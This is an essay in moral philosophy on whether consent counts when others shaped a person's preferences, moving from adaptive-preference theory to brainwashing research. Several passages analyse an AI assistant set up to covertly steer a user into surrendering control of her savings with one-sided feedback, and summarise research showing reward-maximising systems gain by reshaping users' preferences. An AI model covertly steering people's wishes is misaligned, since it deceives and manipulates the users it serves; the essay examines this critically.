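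These limits protect her from outsiders, but they give much less support to someone who wants to rely on weak consent, because that person can usually just decline. The self-denying wife's husband, for example, can refuse a second helping without overruling her about her own meals.

A defender of the ordinary conditions for consent can still object that if sovereignty, or having the last word, is nearly the same as having the power to consent, then the wife's agreement should have full force, because she has the last word. Enoch can answer that consent also serves nonalienation, and that a permission can be weaker when either sovereignty or nonalienation is missing. But he leaves open how much force an agreement has when only sovereignty supports it, and a theory of consent from shaped desires needs an answer to that.

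### Judging the options instead of the injustice

Enoch says he is following the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo, who also looks at the moral quality of a preference's history. She came to the problem through worries about respect. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) discusses a woman who believes it is morally wrong for women to go to school. A government can leave her free to live by this belief and still insult her by officially holding that no such belief could be part of a good life.

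Terlazzo also finds an unfairness in Nussbaum's approach. If only preferences that grew out of deprivation count as adaptive, then a privileged woman who rejects schooling is an authority on her own good, but a deprived woman with the same conviction can become one only by changing her mind.

Terlazzo's 2016 account avoids this by setting a standard for the options a person has rather than for the one she prefers. A preference is suspect if she formed it without any genuinely valuable alternatives. If she later gets such alternatives, thinks them over and keeps her preference, it is no longer suspect, whatever she prefers.

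Terlazzo and Enoch will often agree, since unjust societies tend to leave people with poor options. They disagree about a village where drought, rather than anyone's wrongdoing, has left people with very few options. Preferences formed there are suspect on Terlazzo's account, but on Enoch's they have no deficit as long as the villagers endorse them. The reverse may happen when someone has good options and a liar turns her against one. Enoch finds a deficit straight away, while Terlazzo would first have to argue that the lie had in effect removed the option. This makes Enoch's account easier to apply to cultivated preferences, because a seller can usually change people's desires without removing their alternatives.

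### The activist and the circle

Pettigrew argues that preferences formed under oppression can be perfectly autonomous. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his own problems. The man faces attacks in the street, police intimidation and the risk of losing his job. He can't stop these alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time, working with them becomes one of the things that give his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could defeat the homophobia by himself. His preference is adaptive in the strict sense, and oppression led him to it, but Pettigrew hesitates to call his choices nonautonomous.

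Enoch could answer that the injustice was incidental, as it was for the man with the piano, and that the activist changed because the problem was too big for him to handle alone. If a flood had threatened his town, he would also have joined his neighbours and perhaps come to value working with them. But by the same reasoning, the injustice was incidental for the fox whose grapes Aesop took, since the fox would have turned against the grapes in the same way if a storm had put them out of reach. So Enoch would have to give up his own example or find another way to tell when an injustice is incidental.

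He might do better to say that the activist has made the preference his own, because he understands the oppression better than most people do and endorses collective action knowing what it involves. Pettigrew could reply that nothing needed repair in the first place.

Pettigrew's other example is less convincing. He imagines a society that believes men are innately wise and so never corrects its boys. It brings up girls much as good parents do now, giving them plenty of freedom but penalising selfishness, cruelty and violence. The women end up with sound values and the men with rotten ones. The society treats women unjustly, because it regards them as less fit to govern themselves, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's values lack autonomy. Enoch can agree, because correcting a cruel child does her no injustice, and it was the correction that shaped the girls' values, even if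 their parents had an insulting reason for it.

The more serious objection is that Enoch's theory may be circular. Part of what makes a society oppressive is that people in it don't get what they want, or get only what oppression has taught them to want. Pettigrew imagines a society where women's roles involve caring for others and men's roles reward looking after oneself. The women grow up moderately altruistic and the men moderately self-centred, so everyone gets a role that suits them. None of these preferences is bad in itself. Whether the society is oppressive then depends partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the troubling way, which on Enoch's theory depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks there may be no answer, not just that the answer would be hard to discover.

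Enoch partly anticipates this circularity. He says that the injustice cannot consist in the attack on autonomy that it is supposed to explain, so there has to be some other wrong. In the cases that worry feminists most, other wrongs are easy to find. The self-denying wife's malnutrition and the penalties for eating her share wrong her whatever she wants. Even in the society Pettigrew imagines, someone could object that a woman who wanted one of the men's roles couldn't have it. Pettigrew could remove that feature too, but the fewer independent wrongs there are, the less clear it is that the women's preferences are suspect at all. The circularity causes the most trouble where people are content and nobody seems worse off, as in the savings case.

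### Escaping punishment, or paying attention

Two years later, Pettigrew took up a narrower problem in the Blog of the APA essay that introduced the cases of the ornament and the risky operation. He assumes that injustice matters and asks why some preferences formed under unjust social pressure can support effective consent when others can't. He answers that it depends on how the pressure works.

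The host became generous to avoid punishment. Having the preferences her family demanded was safer than pretending to have them, because someone who pretends may slip up. The patient, by contrast, had met only one view of work, so she came to believe that a life without work has no value, and then formed a preference based on that belief.

Pettigrew contrasts these two, whose consent he doubts, with Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people with stigma and material costs, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt gives in and has a child without wanting one. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Imaginative play, which had seemed dull and repetitive, now seems a way to form a bond, and correcting the child's behaviour, which had seemed authoritarian, now seems a way to help the child discover who they are. Pettigrew thinks that if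 Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though Holt would not have had the first child without the unjust pressure.

Attention to the thing itself changed Holt's mind. Pettigrew compares this to Iris Murdoch's example of M., who at first finds her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified. After thinking about her more carefully, M. decides that she is refreshingly simple and spontaneous.

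Pettigrew attributes the difference to how much room and how many resources people have to exercise their own agency. Someone who faces severe penalties for having the wrong preferences has little room to decide what to prefer. The patient had room but lacked resources, such as other ways of thinking about work. Holt had more of both, because the pressure put Holt in contact with a child and Holt could then judge what that was like. These cases differ in degree, and involuntary hypnosis would be worse than any of them.

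This proposal handles the piano case better than Enoch's does. The kidnapped man spent years attending to the piano, and nobody threatened to punish him if he disliked it. Similarly, the activist found out what collective work was like by doing it. It is less clear what Pettigrew should say about the girls who learned kindness partly because cruelty brought penalties. He could say that those penalties were not unjust, but then he is relying on injustice rather than on the mechanism.

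The mechanisms will also be hard to separate in real cases. A society that punishes childless people is unlikely to be kind to a parent who regrets having a child. Holt would therefore have a strong motive to think well of the games, and might not be able to tell how much of the new attitude came from the child and how much from fear.

### What did the company do wrong?

In the second variant of the savings case, the company set up its assistant to steer the woman towards handing over her accounts. Enoch can find a deficit in her new preference only if he can identify an injustice. He can't say that the company wronged her *by* making her preference nonautonomous, because the wrong is supposed to explain why the preference is nonautonomous. One way to look for an independent wrong is to ask whether the company would have wronged her even if the steering had failed and she had still wanted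 to run her own finances at the end of the year.

It probably would. She was relying on the assistant for help, and nobody told her that the company had set it up to win her account. A human adviser who hid such an aim would betray a client's trust even if the client ignored the advice. The assistant's remarks, though true, were one-sided and also misled her about her ability. This is close to Enoch's example of someone who lies to a musician about her prospects.

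Enoch also allows that an earlier violation of autonomy can explain a later deficit in autonomy. If the assistant misled the woman in March into letting it pay her bills, it interfered with her decision about the bills, and that wrong may count against the preference she has in December. But the argument would still be circular if we divided the year into many tiny changes of preference and called each of them an attack on her autonomy.

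The wrong must also have shaped her preference in the appropriate way, and the company's greed may not have. If a sincere friend with nothing to gain had given her the same one-sided feedback, she might have changed just as much. The secrecy probably did contribute, since she would have taken the praise less seriously if she had known its purpose. The one-sided picture of her abilities contributed most clearly, because a fair description of her record might well have left her wanting to keep her accounts. So Enoch's best argument against her consent is that the company misled her, and that argument would be almost as strong if the company earned no fee.

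The usual conditions for consent also rule out misleading her, but the company could meet them by showing her a complete and fair record before she agreed. If she still wanted the assistant to take over, then on Enoch's view her preference might still be deficient until she made it her own from motives that the year of steering did not produce.

The size of the deficit is hard to judge because Enoch treats both the seriousness of an injustice and how much it contributed to the preference as relevant, but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. A year of slanted feedback is a minor injustice compared with a lifetime of subordination, but it may have contributed more than anything else to this preference.

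Pettigrew also assumes that the pressure was unjust, so he needs an independent wrong and can point to the same ones. His attention to mechanisms gives a more mixed result. The assistant used praise rather than punishment, so the woman had far more room than the host did as a child. But the forbidden toy experiment suggested that how much room a person has may be a poor guide to how much someone else has changed what she wants.

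She was also short of information, though less so than the patient, because she still had her bank statements and her friends.

The woman is like Holt in one respect. Each time she handed over a chore, she learned what life was like without it, and she may have discovered that she enjoyed her free evenings. A preference formed this way could support her consent. But the assistant kept directing her attention to her mistakes, whereas no one chose which parts of parenthood Holt would notice. If her preference came mainly from the assistant's influence, she is closer to the patient, who had only ever heard one view of work. Her experience and the assistant's influence probably both played a part, and she may not know which mattered more.

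## Should agreement be judged by the old preferences or the new ones?

The woman in the savings case would have refused in January to let the assistant manage her money, but in December she agrees. Enoch and Pettigrew ask whether something went wrong in between. Even if nothing did, her earlier and later preferences conflict, and both are hers, so anyone who wants to respect her wishes has to know which set to respect. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a problem for someone planning her own life, and their answers need some adjustment before they apply to consent.

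### Earlier, present and later selves

Ordinary consent practice favours the present self. A patient who agreed to an operation on Monday can change her mind on Tuesday, and the surgeon must stop. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. If friends invite her to join a band on the day a university offers her a place, it would be odd for her to join the band for the sake of the person she used to be. But favouring the present self gives the woman no protection from the company, which only has to change her preferences before asking for her consent.

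A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit supports judging agreement by the old preferences. In Pettigrew's version, Pyotr is a young Russian socialist who signs a legal document giving the land he will inherit to the peasants who work it. He fears that he will become bourgeois with age, so he asks his wife, Anna, to promise that she will refuse if he ever asks her to void the document. Years later he does ask. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, which is puzzling because the person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it. Parfit argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the person to whom Anna made the promise.

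On that explanation, the January woman could overrule the December one. But the case may be persuasive largely because the young man's ideals are admirable. Suppose instead that a greedy young nobleman makes his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and he later becomes generous. Few people would want her to hold him to that promise, although he has changed just as much.

Sometimes the later self's preferences clearly matter. In an example of Pettigrew's, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it then, so his present taste in rollercoasters is a poor reason to pay. Parfit thought that theories that base reasons on a person's desires could not explain why future reasons have authority now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees with Parfit that future reasons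 sometimes have this authority.

Erik's tastes will change whatever he does, but it is harder to defer to the later self when the choice itself determines who that self will be. The philosopher L. A. Paul made such choices famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that transformative experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change their core preferences. For example, someone who now prefers a childless life may adopt a child and come to prefer being a parent. Paul's own answer is that part of living authentically is discovering how one responds to what one has chosen, even if it brings hardship, in a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*. That could be a good reason for someone to adopt, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to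 change her without asking.

Krister Bykvist discusses a more awkward case, in which a man will wish he were single if he marries and wish he were married if he doesn't. Whichever he chooses, his later self will wish he had chosen the other. Bykvist concludes that only a person's feelings about the life he actually leads matter, so the man should compare how he would feel about marriage if he married with how he would feel about single life if he stayed single.

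### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew proposes that a person should give some weight to all her selves, much as a committee gives some weight to each member. If she knows how each option will turn out, the value of an option is

*V* = *w*(past) × *U*(past) + *w*(present) × *U*(present) + *w*(future) × *U*(future)

where *U* is how much each self values the option and the weights add up to 1. The future self in the formula is the one she will have if she takes that option. If she is unsure how things will turn out, she works out this sum for each possibility, multiplies it by the probability, and adds up the results.

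His main example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values independence and doesn't much like the idea of police work, but she knows that people tend to absorb the values of their workplace. Her past and present selves give police work a value of 2, and the police officer she would become gives it 18. All her selves, including the conservation officer she would become, give conservation work 6. Her choice then depends on how much weight she gives to her future self:

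| Weight on the future self | Value of joining the police | Value of conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 7.3 | 6 |

Pettigrew doesn't think rationality dictates one set of weights for past, present and future selves. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he suggests that a past self who made sacrifices may have some claim on the present one, and that the present self may perhaps favour its own values a little. He also suggests giving less weight to selves who are distant in time or have very different values. For example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will want to keep it for his children. If only distance in time reduced the retired Fernando's weight, a strong enough desire to keep the money would always win. Pettigrew avoids this by also giving the retired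 Fernando less weight the more his values differ from Fernando's present ones.

In the savings case, this discount gives the woman some protection. Without it, a company could make almost any option come out best by making her later self enthusiastic enough about it. But the protection weakens if the company proceeds in small steps. The woman who hands over one bill in March differs little from the woman who hands over two in April, so each self might approve the next step, even though the January woman would give little weight to the December woman.

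The sum also requires a common scale for the enthusiasm of different selves, and it is far from clear how to check that Aneri's 18 as a police officer represents three times as much enthusiasm as her 6 as a conservation officer. Pettigrew defends such comparisons at length. Even if they are possible, the sum is a guide to what a person should choose and doesn't settle what others may do to her. If it favoured handing over the savings, the company would still need her agreement before moving the money.

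### Being glad about it afterwards

People who steer others often expect to be thanked later. In a 1972 article on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin wrote that parents who restrict a child are wagering that the child will come to see the wisdom of the restriction. Donald VanDeVeer later criticised the stronger view that an intervention can be justified by subsequent consent, meaning later approval from the person it has changed.

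One problem is timing, because consent makes an act permissible at the time of the act, and approval a year later comes too late to do that. The person can forgive the act or give up her right to complain, but forgiving it implies that it was wrong.

The more serious problem with relying on later approval is that the intervention may have produced it. If such approval were enough, brainwashing would be justified whenever it worked thoroughly. Later approval can still be useful evidence when the intervention didn't create the desire behind it. Someone pulled unconscious from a river may be glad of the rescue afterwards because she very probably wanted to live all along.

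Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a man who is firmly opposed to adopting a child. The government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting one, and he comes to love the child. When the government reveals its methods, he says he is happy that it used them, because otherwise he would not have had the most important thing in his life. Pettigrew thinks the methods still seem incompatible with the man's autonomy.

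His approval still has some authority over what happens next. A social worker who took the child away because his former self had never wanted one would wrong him terribly. Similarly, in the savings case, the woman's agreement in December might permit the assistant to manage her money from then on, even if it cannot excuse the assistant's conduct over the year that led up to it.

Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that gladness like the father's can be entirely reasonable and still fail to justify the choice. Her clearest example is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love the child and will not wish that she had waited. That preference will be reasonable and will not rest on false beliefs, yet she ought to wait until she is older.

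Harman uses the example to reject a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and doesn't expect to be a worse judge by then, she should have that preference now. The principle fails because what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves and what she is like. The mother's later preference is reasonable because she loves her child, but at fourteen she has no child to love.

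Harman's example of joining the army reserves in peacetime is closer to the savings case. The recruit expects to become tougher and more respectful of authority, and to value these changes afterwards. Harman thinks this expectation is not a good argument for enlisting. By the same reasoning, it can be sensible for the December woman to value her free evenings, but that doesn't show she should have wanted the change in January.

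Pettigrew also objects that this reasoning ignores what the person wants now and makes the wrong comparison about the future. Suppose that in December the woman values the assistant's management at 5 and managing her own money at 1, but would have valued managing her own money at 8 if nobody had steered her. She is glad of the change because 5 is more than 1. Pettigrew thinks the 5 should instead be compared with the 8, so she could be sincerely glad and still have lost out.

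In a related 2017 article on adaptive preferences, Terlazzo argued that the same preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another. Once an experience has transformed someone, getting what she now wants may be better for her than getting what she used to want, even though her earlier self would have been better off with the other life. This explains why it can be cruel to take away what a deprived person has come to love, and also wrong to have made her love it. The argument doesn't settle which point of view a third party should adopt, and perhaps no single one suits both judgments.

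### "As judged by themselves"

The same problem affects a popular standard for public policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend "nudges", which influence what people choose without removing any option, for instance by listing one option first. Sunstein (2016) repeats in *As Judged by Themselves* that the aim is to make people better off by their own judgment. The standard works well for a satellite navigation system, since following the directions doesn't change where drivers want to go.

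A nudge may also change what people want, and Sunstein (2017) asks in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* whether their judgment before or after the nudge should count. Relying on the later judgment could justify the pressure put on the father who adopted. But if we rely on the earlier one, we would have to condemn a teacher who gives a reluctant pupil a love of poetry.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the standard gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They suggest that facts about welfare might decide the matter, although it may be impossible to compare such different lives. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a stronger worry, that the standard often seems to give the wrong answer in such cases. This problem matters more for consent, because an official can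 look for further reasons when the standard gives no unique answer, but a standard that permits subliminal messages needs correcting.

### Binding a later self

If the January woman suspects that her preferences will change, she might try to limit her later choices in advance. This is easiest to defend in cases of temptation. Pettigrew imagines wanting to spend five minutes on social media at one o'clock. He would rather not log on at all than spend half an hour there, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay that long. Afterwards he will wish he had stopped after five minutes. If he first installs an app that logs him off after five minutes, he frustrates a desire that lasts half an hour and that he rejects both before and after.

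Even so, the app takes away the option that the tempted self most wants, and many philosophers think that taking away someone's options reduces her autonomy. Pettigrew points out that whether this matters depends on whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person.

Fernando's pension is a harder case because his new values will not go away after half an hour. He may have good reason to commit himself to the donation, but if every plan bound people permanently, nobody could act on a change of mind.

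An assistant might have to enforce such a commitment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If she is only hungry, her case is like the social media one, and the assistant should probably refuse, or at least wait an hour and ask again. If she has thought about it and decided that she would rather enjoy her meals, her case is more like Fernando's.

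Waiting helps to tell temptation from a lasting change, but not to tell a good lasting change from a bad one. Suppose that in January the woman had told her bank to delay any transfer to an automated manager for thirty days. The delay would protect her from a passing mood. It would do little about a preference that the company had spent a year building, since she would almost certainly still have it in February. (Instructing an assistant not to let her change is also quite different from agreeing in advance that it may change her.)

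### A model in which the system can change the person

Carroll and colleagues imagine a second version of Alice's story, in which developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up content with her fast food, which would have horrified her earlier self.

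To study such cases, they modify a standard model in machine learning, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, a system observes the state of the world and takes an action, which may change the state. A reward function scores each step, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one to another. She may therefore score the same step differently after her cognitive state changes, and the designer has to decide which score to use.

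In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. He scores each step as follows:

| | Bob's natural self | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | +10 | −100 |
| The system shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the designer decides that whoever Bob is at the start of each step should score that step. This seems fair, since he is the one living through it. The first exposure scores −100, because his natural self hates it, and each later exposure scores +100. The totals are:

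| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

From the third step on, the policy with the highest score is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. This depends on how his natural self scores being left alone. If he gave each such step +100, influencing him would always leave the system 200 points behind. So the system has a reason to change Bob only because the conspiracy theorist is easier to please than his natural self.

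Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average score per step after the change than any policy could earn without changing her. Then over a long enough period, every policy that is best by this scoring will change her, because changing her loses a limited number of points, while the gain continues at every later step. Bob's change is reversible, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is the same. Influencing him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one.

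The theorem shows that a designer who simply adds up satisfaction over a long period gives the system an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. It identifies which policy scores best, but training may not find that policy. The theorem also doesn't establish that the change is bad, since teaching someone to enjoy chess could meet the same condition.

One could object that Bob's natural self should have scored conspiracy theories much lower if he knew they would change him for good. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

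Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It does rule out slow campaigns of influence, and in Bob's case two steps are too few for influence to be worthwhile. But a system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which attracts people at once and causes disillusionment later that a system planning further ahead would take into account.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

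Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences they use for scoring. They test these objectives on several examples, including one adapted from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he is living as a poet, he will dislike it.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Best policy for Bob, starting as his natural self | Best policy for Derek |
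|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at that step | influence him, over three or more steps | leave him alone |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | influence him | encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | leave him alone | encourage him |
| Natural-shifts reward | those he would have had at that step without the system | leave him alone | encourage him |
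| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at that step, using only policies that leave his preferences to develop as they would have without the system | leave him alone | leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | the person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | leave him alone | encourage him |
| Privileged reward | those of one self the designer has picked | depends on the self | depends on the self |
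| ParetoUD | every self he could become | leave him alone | leave him alone |

Final reward most closely matches subsequent consent, and it leaves the most room for manipulation. A single exposure is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because only his preferences after conversion determine the score. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare replies after reading them. The savings case in which nobody meant to steer the woman is similar, since the ratings came from someone the earlier replies had already affected.

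Optimizing initial reward protects Bob's natural self, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one, even if he later comes to his senses. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Respecting someone's original wishes can also change them into someone who regrets those wishes. The assistant encourages Derek to be a poet because that was his original ambition, but once he has become one, he scores every step −10.

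Constrained real-time reward avoids changing people at all, which also rules out good changes. A tutor or therapist under this constraint could not help people want something better than they would have come to want anyway.

### Why unanimity usually means doing nothing

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved for one self without making things worse for another. Its appeal is that no self would judge itself worse off than if the system had never existed.

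In Bob's case, this leaves only inaction. Each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, his natural self scores it 110 points below doing nothing, so that self vetoes any policy that includes one. His conspiracy-theorist self would gain 200 points each time, but because the rule requires unanimity, this gain can't outweigh the objection. The conspiracy theorist also hates inaction, but he can't veto it, because the rule compares every policy with inaction, and inaction always ties with itself. The rule therefore favours whichever self prefers to be left alone.

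The veto also extends to selves who may never exist. In one version of the savings case, the woman asked the assistant to help her let go of her accounts, and her January and December selves both approve. But the assistant could presumably have turned her into a fierce believer in managing one's own money, and if that self would reject the help, it blocks the policy. The more ways a system has of changing people, the more possible selves could object. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction will be the only acceptable policy in many settings, and suggest this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

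Diana's case shows why a better formula may not exist. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy she does, and she then approves of being nudged when tired. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would still nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, so something outside the scores must explain the difference.

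This is the paper's most useful result for consent. Deliberate steering and an accident of training could leave the woman with identical scores, so no way of weighing her old preferences against her new ones can show whether one wronged her more. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the model also cannot directly represent a preference about how one's preferences change. Such a preference distinguishes the woman who asked for help.

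### From choosing a self to judging the change

Later work has extended the problem to whole societies and tried to set standards for how preferences change, instead of choosing between the earlier and later self. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses the model of Carroll and colleagues to argue that a system closely fitted to people's past preferences will become steadily less aligned as generations and circumstances change. This adds to the case against letting the earlier self's preferences decide, though it concerns cultural shifts more than one person's change of mind.

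Kanwal and Tran propose that designers judge how a person's preferences change over time. The change should be coherent, well grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation. It should also leave her better able to act, and she should endorse it on reflection. They separate passing wants from practical goals, commitments and basic values. This distinction helps with Alice's case, because a craving for chips is a weaker reason to drop her instruction than a new view of what makes life worth living.

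Reflective endorsement raises the original question again, because Kanwal and Tran still need to say whether the January woman or the December woman does the reflecting, and each may prefer to be the way she is. The requirements about evidence and manipulation are more promising, because no one would have to decide which version of her to believe before checking whether the assistant described her abilities to her fairly.

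## What does the brainwashing controversy show about cultivated commitment?

In the savings case, a company changes how one woman feels about her money. Since the 1950s, psychologists and sociologists have argued, mostly under the name "brainwashing", about a larger change, in which an organisation gives people a new faith or politics that they then defend as their own. The word suggests a method nobody can resist, and the evidence for any such method is very weak. It is harder to say whether some groups cultivate commitment by gentler means and, if they do, how much a member's agreement should count.

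### Thought reform in China

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" as a translation of a Chinese expression meaning "wash brain", which referred to the indoctrination that followed the Communist takeover. Scholars usually translate the programme's official name as "thought reform". In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed forty Westerners and Chinese who had been through it. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton (1961) described two overlapping parts of the programme. In confession, people exposed and renounced the evil in their past and present. In re-education, they remade themselves in the Communist image. Lifton thought thought reform was one of the most powerful attempts ever made to manipulate people, but he rejected the popular picture of an irresistible, magical technique.

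Much of the pressure came from small groups. In *Brainwashing*, Schein (1960) explained that Soviet interrogators had traditionally isolated prisoners, while the Chinese put each prisoner among others who were at least as far along in their reform. Outside the prisons, study groups of ten or twelve people met in villages, schools and factories. Each member wrote a detailed autobiography, and the others searched it for reactionary tendencies. Members could raise doubts about the official view, but everyone else then had to argue for it until the group agreed. Leaders rewarded confession and promised leniency to prisoners who cooperated.

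Schein's explanation of why this sometimes worked resembles Elster's account of the fox. Members grew to know each other too well to hide their feelings, so each had to reconsider his past sincerely. Each also knew that he would have to accept the ideology whatever he thought of it, which made him more likely to find something good in it.

Chinese thought reform seems to have converted few of the people whom Western researchers met. The psychologist Dick Anthony, a leading critic of brainwashing theories, counted two of Lifton's forty subjects and one or two of Schein's fifteen who came out expressing sympathy for communism, and none who became a Communist. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who disagreed with Anthony about nearly everything else, gave him the benefit of the doubt on these findings (Zablocki 2005). The count probably understates the programme's success, because Lifton met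 his subjects in Hong Kong, and a wholehearted Chinese convert had little reason to go there. Still, it suggests that extreme pressure produces obedience much more reliably than belief.

Lifton wanted his findings to apply beyond China, so a late chapter of *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* lists eight themes for judging any environment. "Milieu control", for example, means controlling what members hear and say to one another. "Loading the language" means replacing argument with stock phrases that end discussion. Under "doctrine over person", a member whose experience conflicts with the doctrine learns to distrust her experience. By the 1980s, Lifton had heard that people were using this chapter to talk recruits out of new religious groups, and that leaders of such groups were studying it to show that it didn't describe them.

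### From prisons to weekend workshops

The most influential attempt to apply these ideas to new religions came from Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist in California who interviewed many former members. She thought a group could reform people's thinking without locking them up. On her account, the group hides from recruits that it plans to change them, and controls their time and surroundings. It makes them feel powerless and dependent, discourages their old habits and rewards new ones. It also teaches a closed system of ideas, in which any criticism is taken to show a fault in the critic.

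Singer's first condition, keeping the person unaware of the plan, also holds in the savings case. Her claim that physical force is unnecessary is the most disputed part of her theory. Richardson's *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements* sceptically summarises it as the idea that groups can manipulate recruits through affection or guilt instead. But the claim isn't absurd, since gentle pressure worked better than harsh pressure in the forbidden toy experiment.

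Public fear grew after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana. Many people asked how adults could agree to kill themselves because one man told them to, and mind control seemed to explain it. The sociologist Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, points out that the deaths are poor evidence of agreement, because nearly 300 of the dead were under seventeen, the babies had cyanide squirted down their throats, and several people died of gunshot wounds as they tried to escape. After Jonestown, the press and the public became more sympathetic to arguments for "deprogramming", in which parents paid someone to kidnap their adult child and hold her until she renounced her faith.

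### How many workshop guests joined?

The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea, worried Western parents more than any other group. Its members, known as Moonies, gave up careers to sell flowers in the street and married partners Moon had chosen. The church let Eileen Barker study its British branch, though she insisted on independent funding and a full membership list so she could draw a random sample. She interviewed members, usually for eight hours or more, gave questionnaires to them and to comparison groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

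She also followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) reports in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90 percent of them did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) put the share of all guests who were full-time members after two years at 4 percent.

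The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter got very similar results from 104 potential recruits in the United States. About 70 percent of them left after the first weekend, and about 9 percent eventually joined. Some guests dropped out late even though they accepted the church's teachings about as much as the people who joined. They differed mainly in having closer ties to people outside the church. Accepting the teachings was apparently not enough to make someone join.

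Galanti (1984), an anthropologist, attended a three-day workshop at Camp K in northern California under an assumed identity, expecting to see brainwashing. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, she writes that she saw none of the techniques she expected, but that subtler ways of socialising guests had a powerful influence on her. Her report is one person's impression, and she had gone looking for influence, but it does show that someone can be on guard against the wrong techniques.

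### What do these figures rule out?

Parents heard that the church's techniques were almost irresistible and irreversible. Barker's figures refute both claims. Most of the recruits whose parents had them kidnapped would have left on their own, and Barker found that many went back to the movement more fanatical than before.

The figures are consistent with the weaker claim that the workshops changed some people's commitments. If only 0.1% of similar people would have joined after reading an honest leaflet about the church, the workshops made joining a hundred times more likely, even though 90% of guests refused. But if the guests were already looking for a religious community, and 9% would have joined after reading the leaflet, the workshops had very little effect. We can't tell from Barker's comparison groups how much effect the workshops had, because nobody randomly assigned people to a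 workshop or a leaflet.

Defenders of the brainwashing idea also say that 4 percent is a high success rate for a weekend, given that the people it persuaded gave up their jobs and homes. That is a fair point about the size of the commitment. A low success rate can also matter a great deal when an organisation approaches enough people. If the company in the savings case steered a million users and changed the minds of 4 percent, it would gain 40,000 accounts, although any particular user would probably have resisted.

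Another theory was that recruits were unusually weak or pathetic. According to Barker, psychological tests comparing them with the general population gave this little support. The remaining explanation is an interaction between the person and the setting, which she had expected from the start. She thought it unlikely that the church wholly controlled its recruits, and equally unlikely that they had chosen without any outside pressure, as members often claimed they had.

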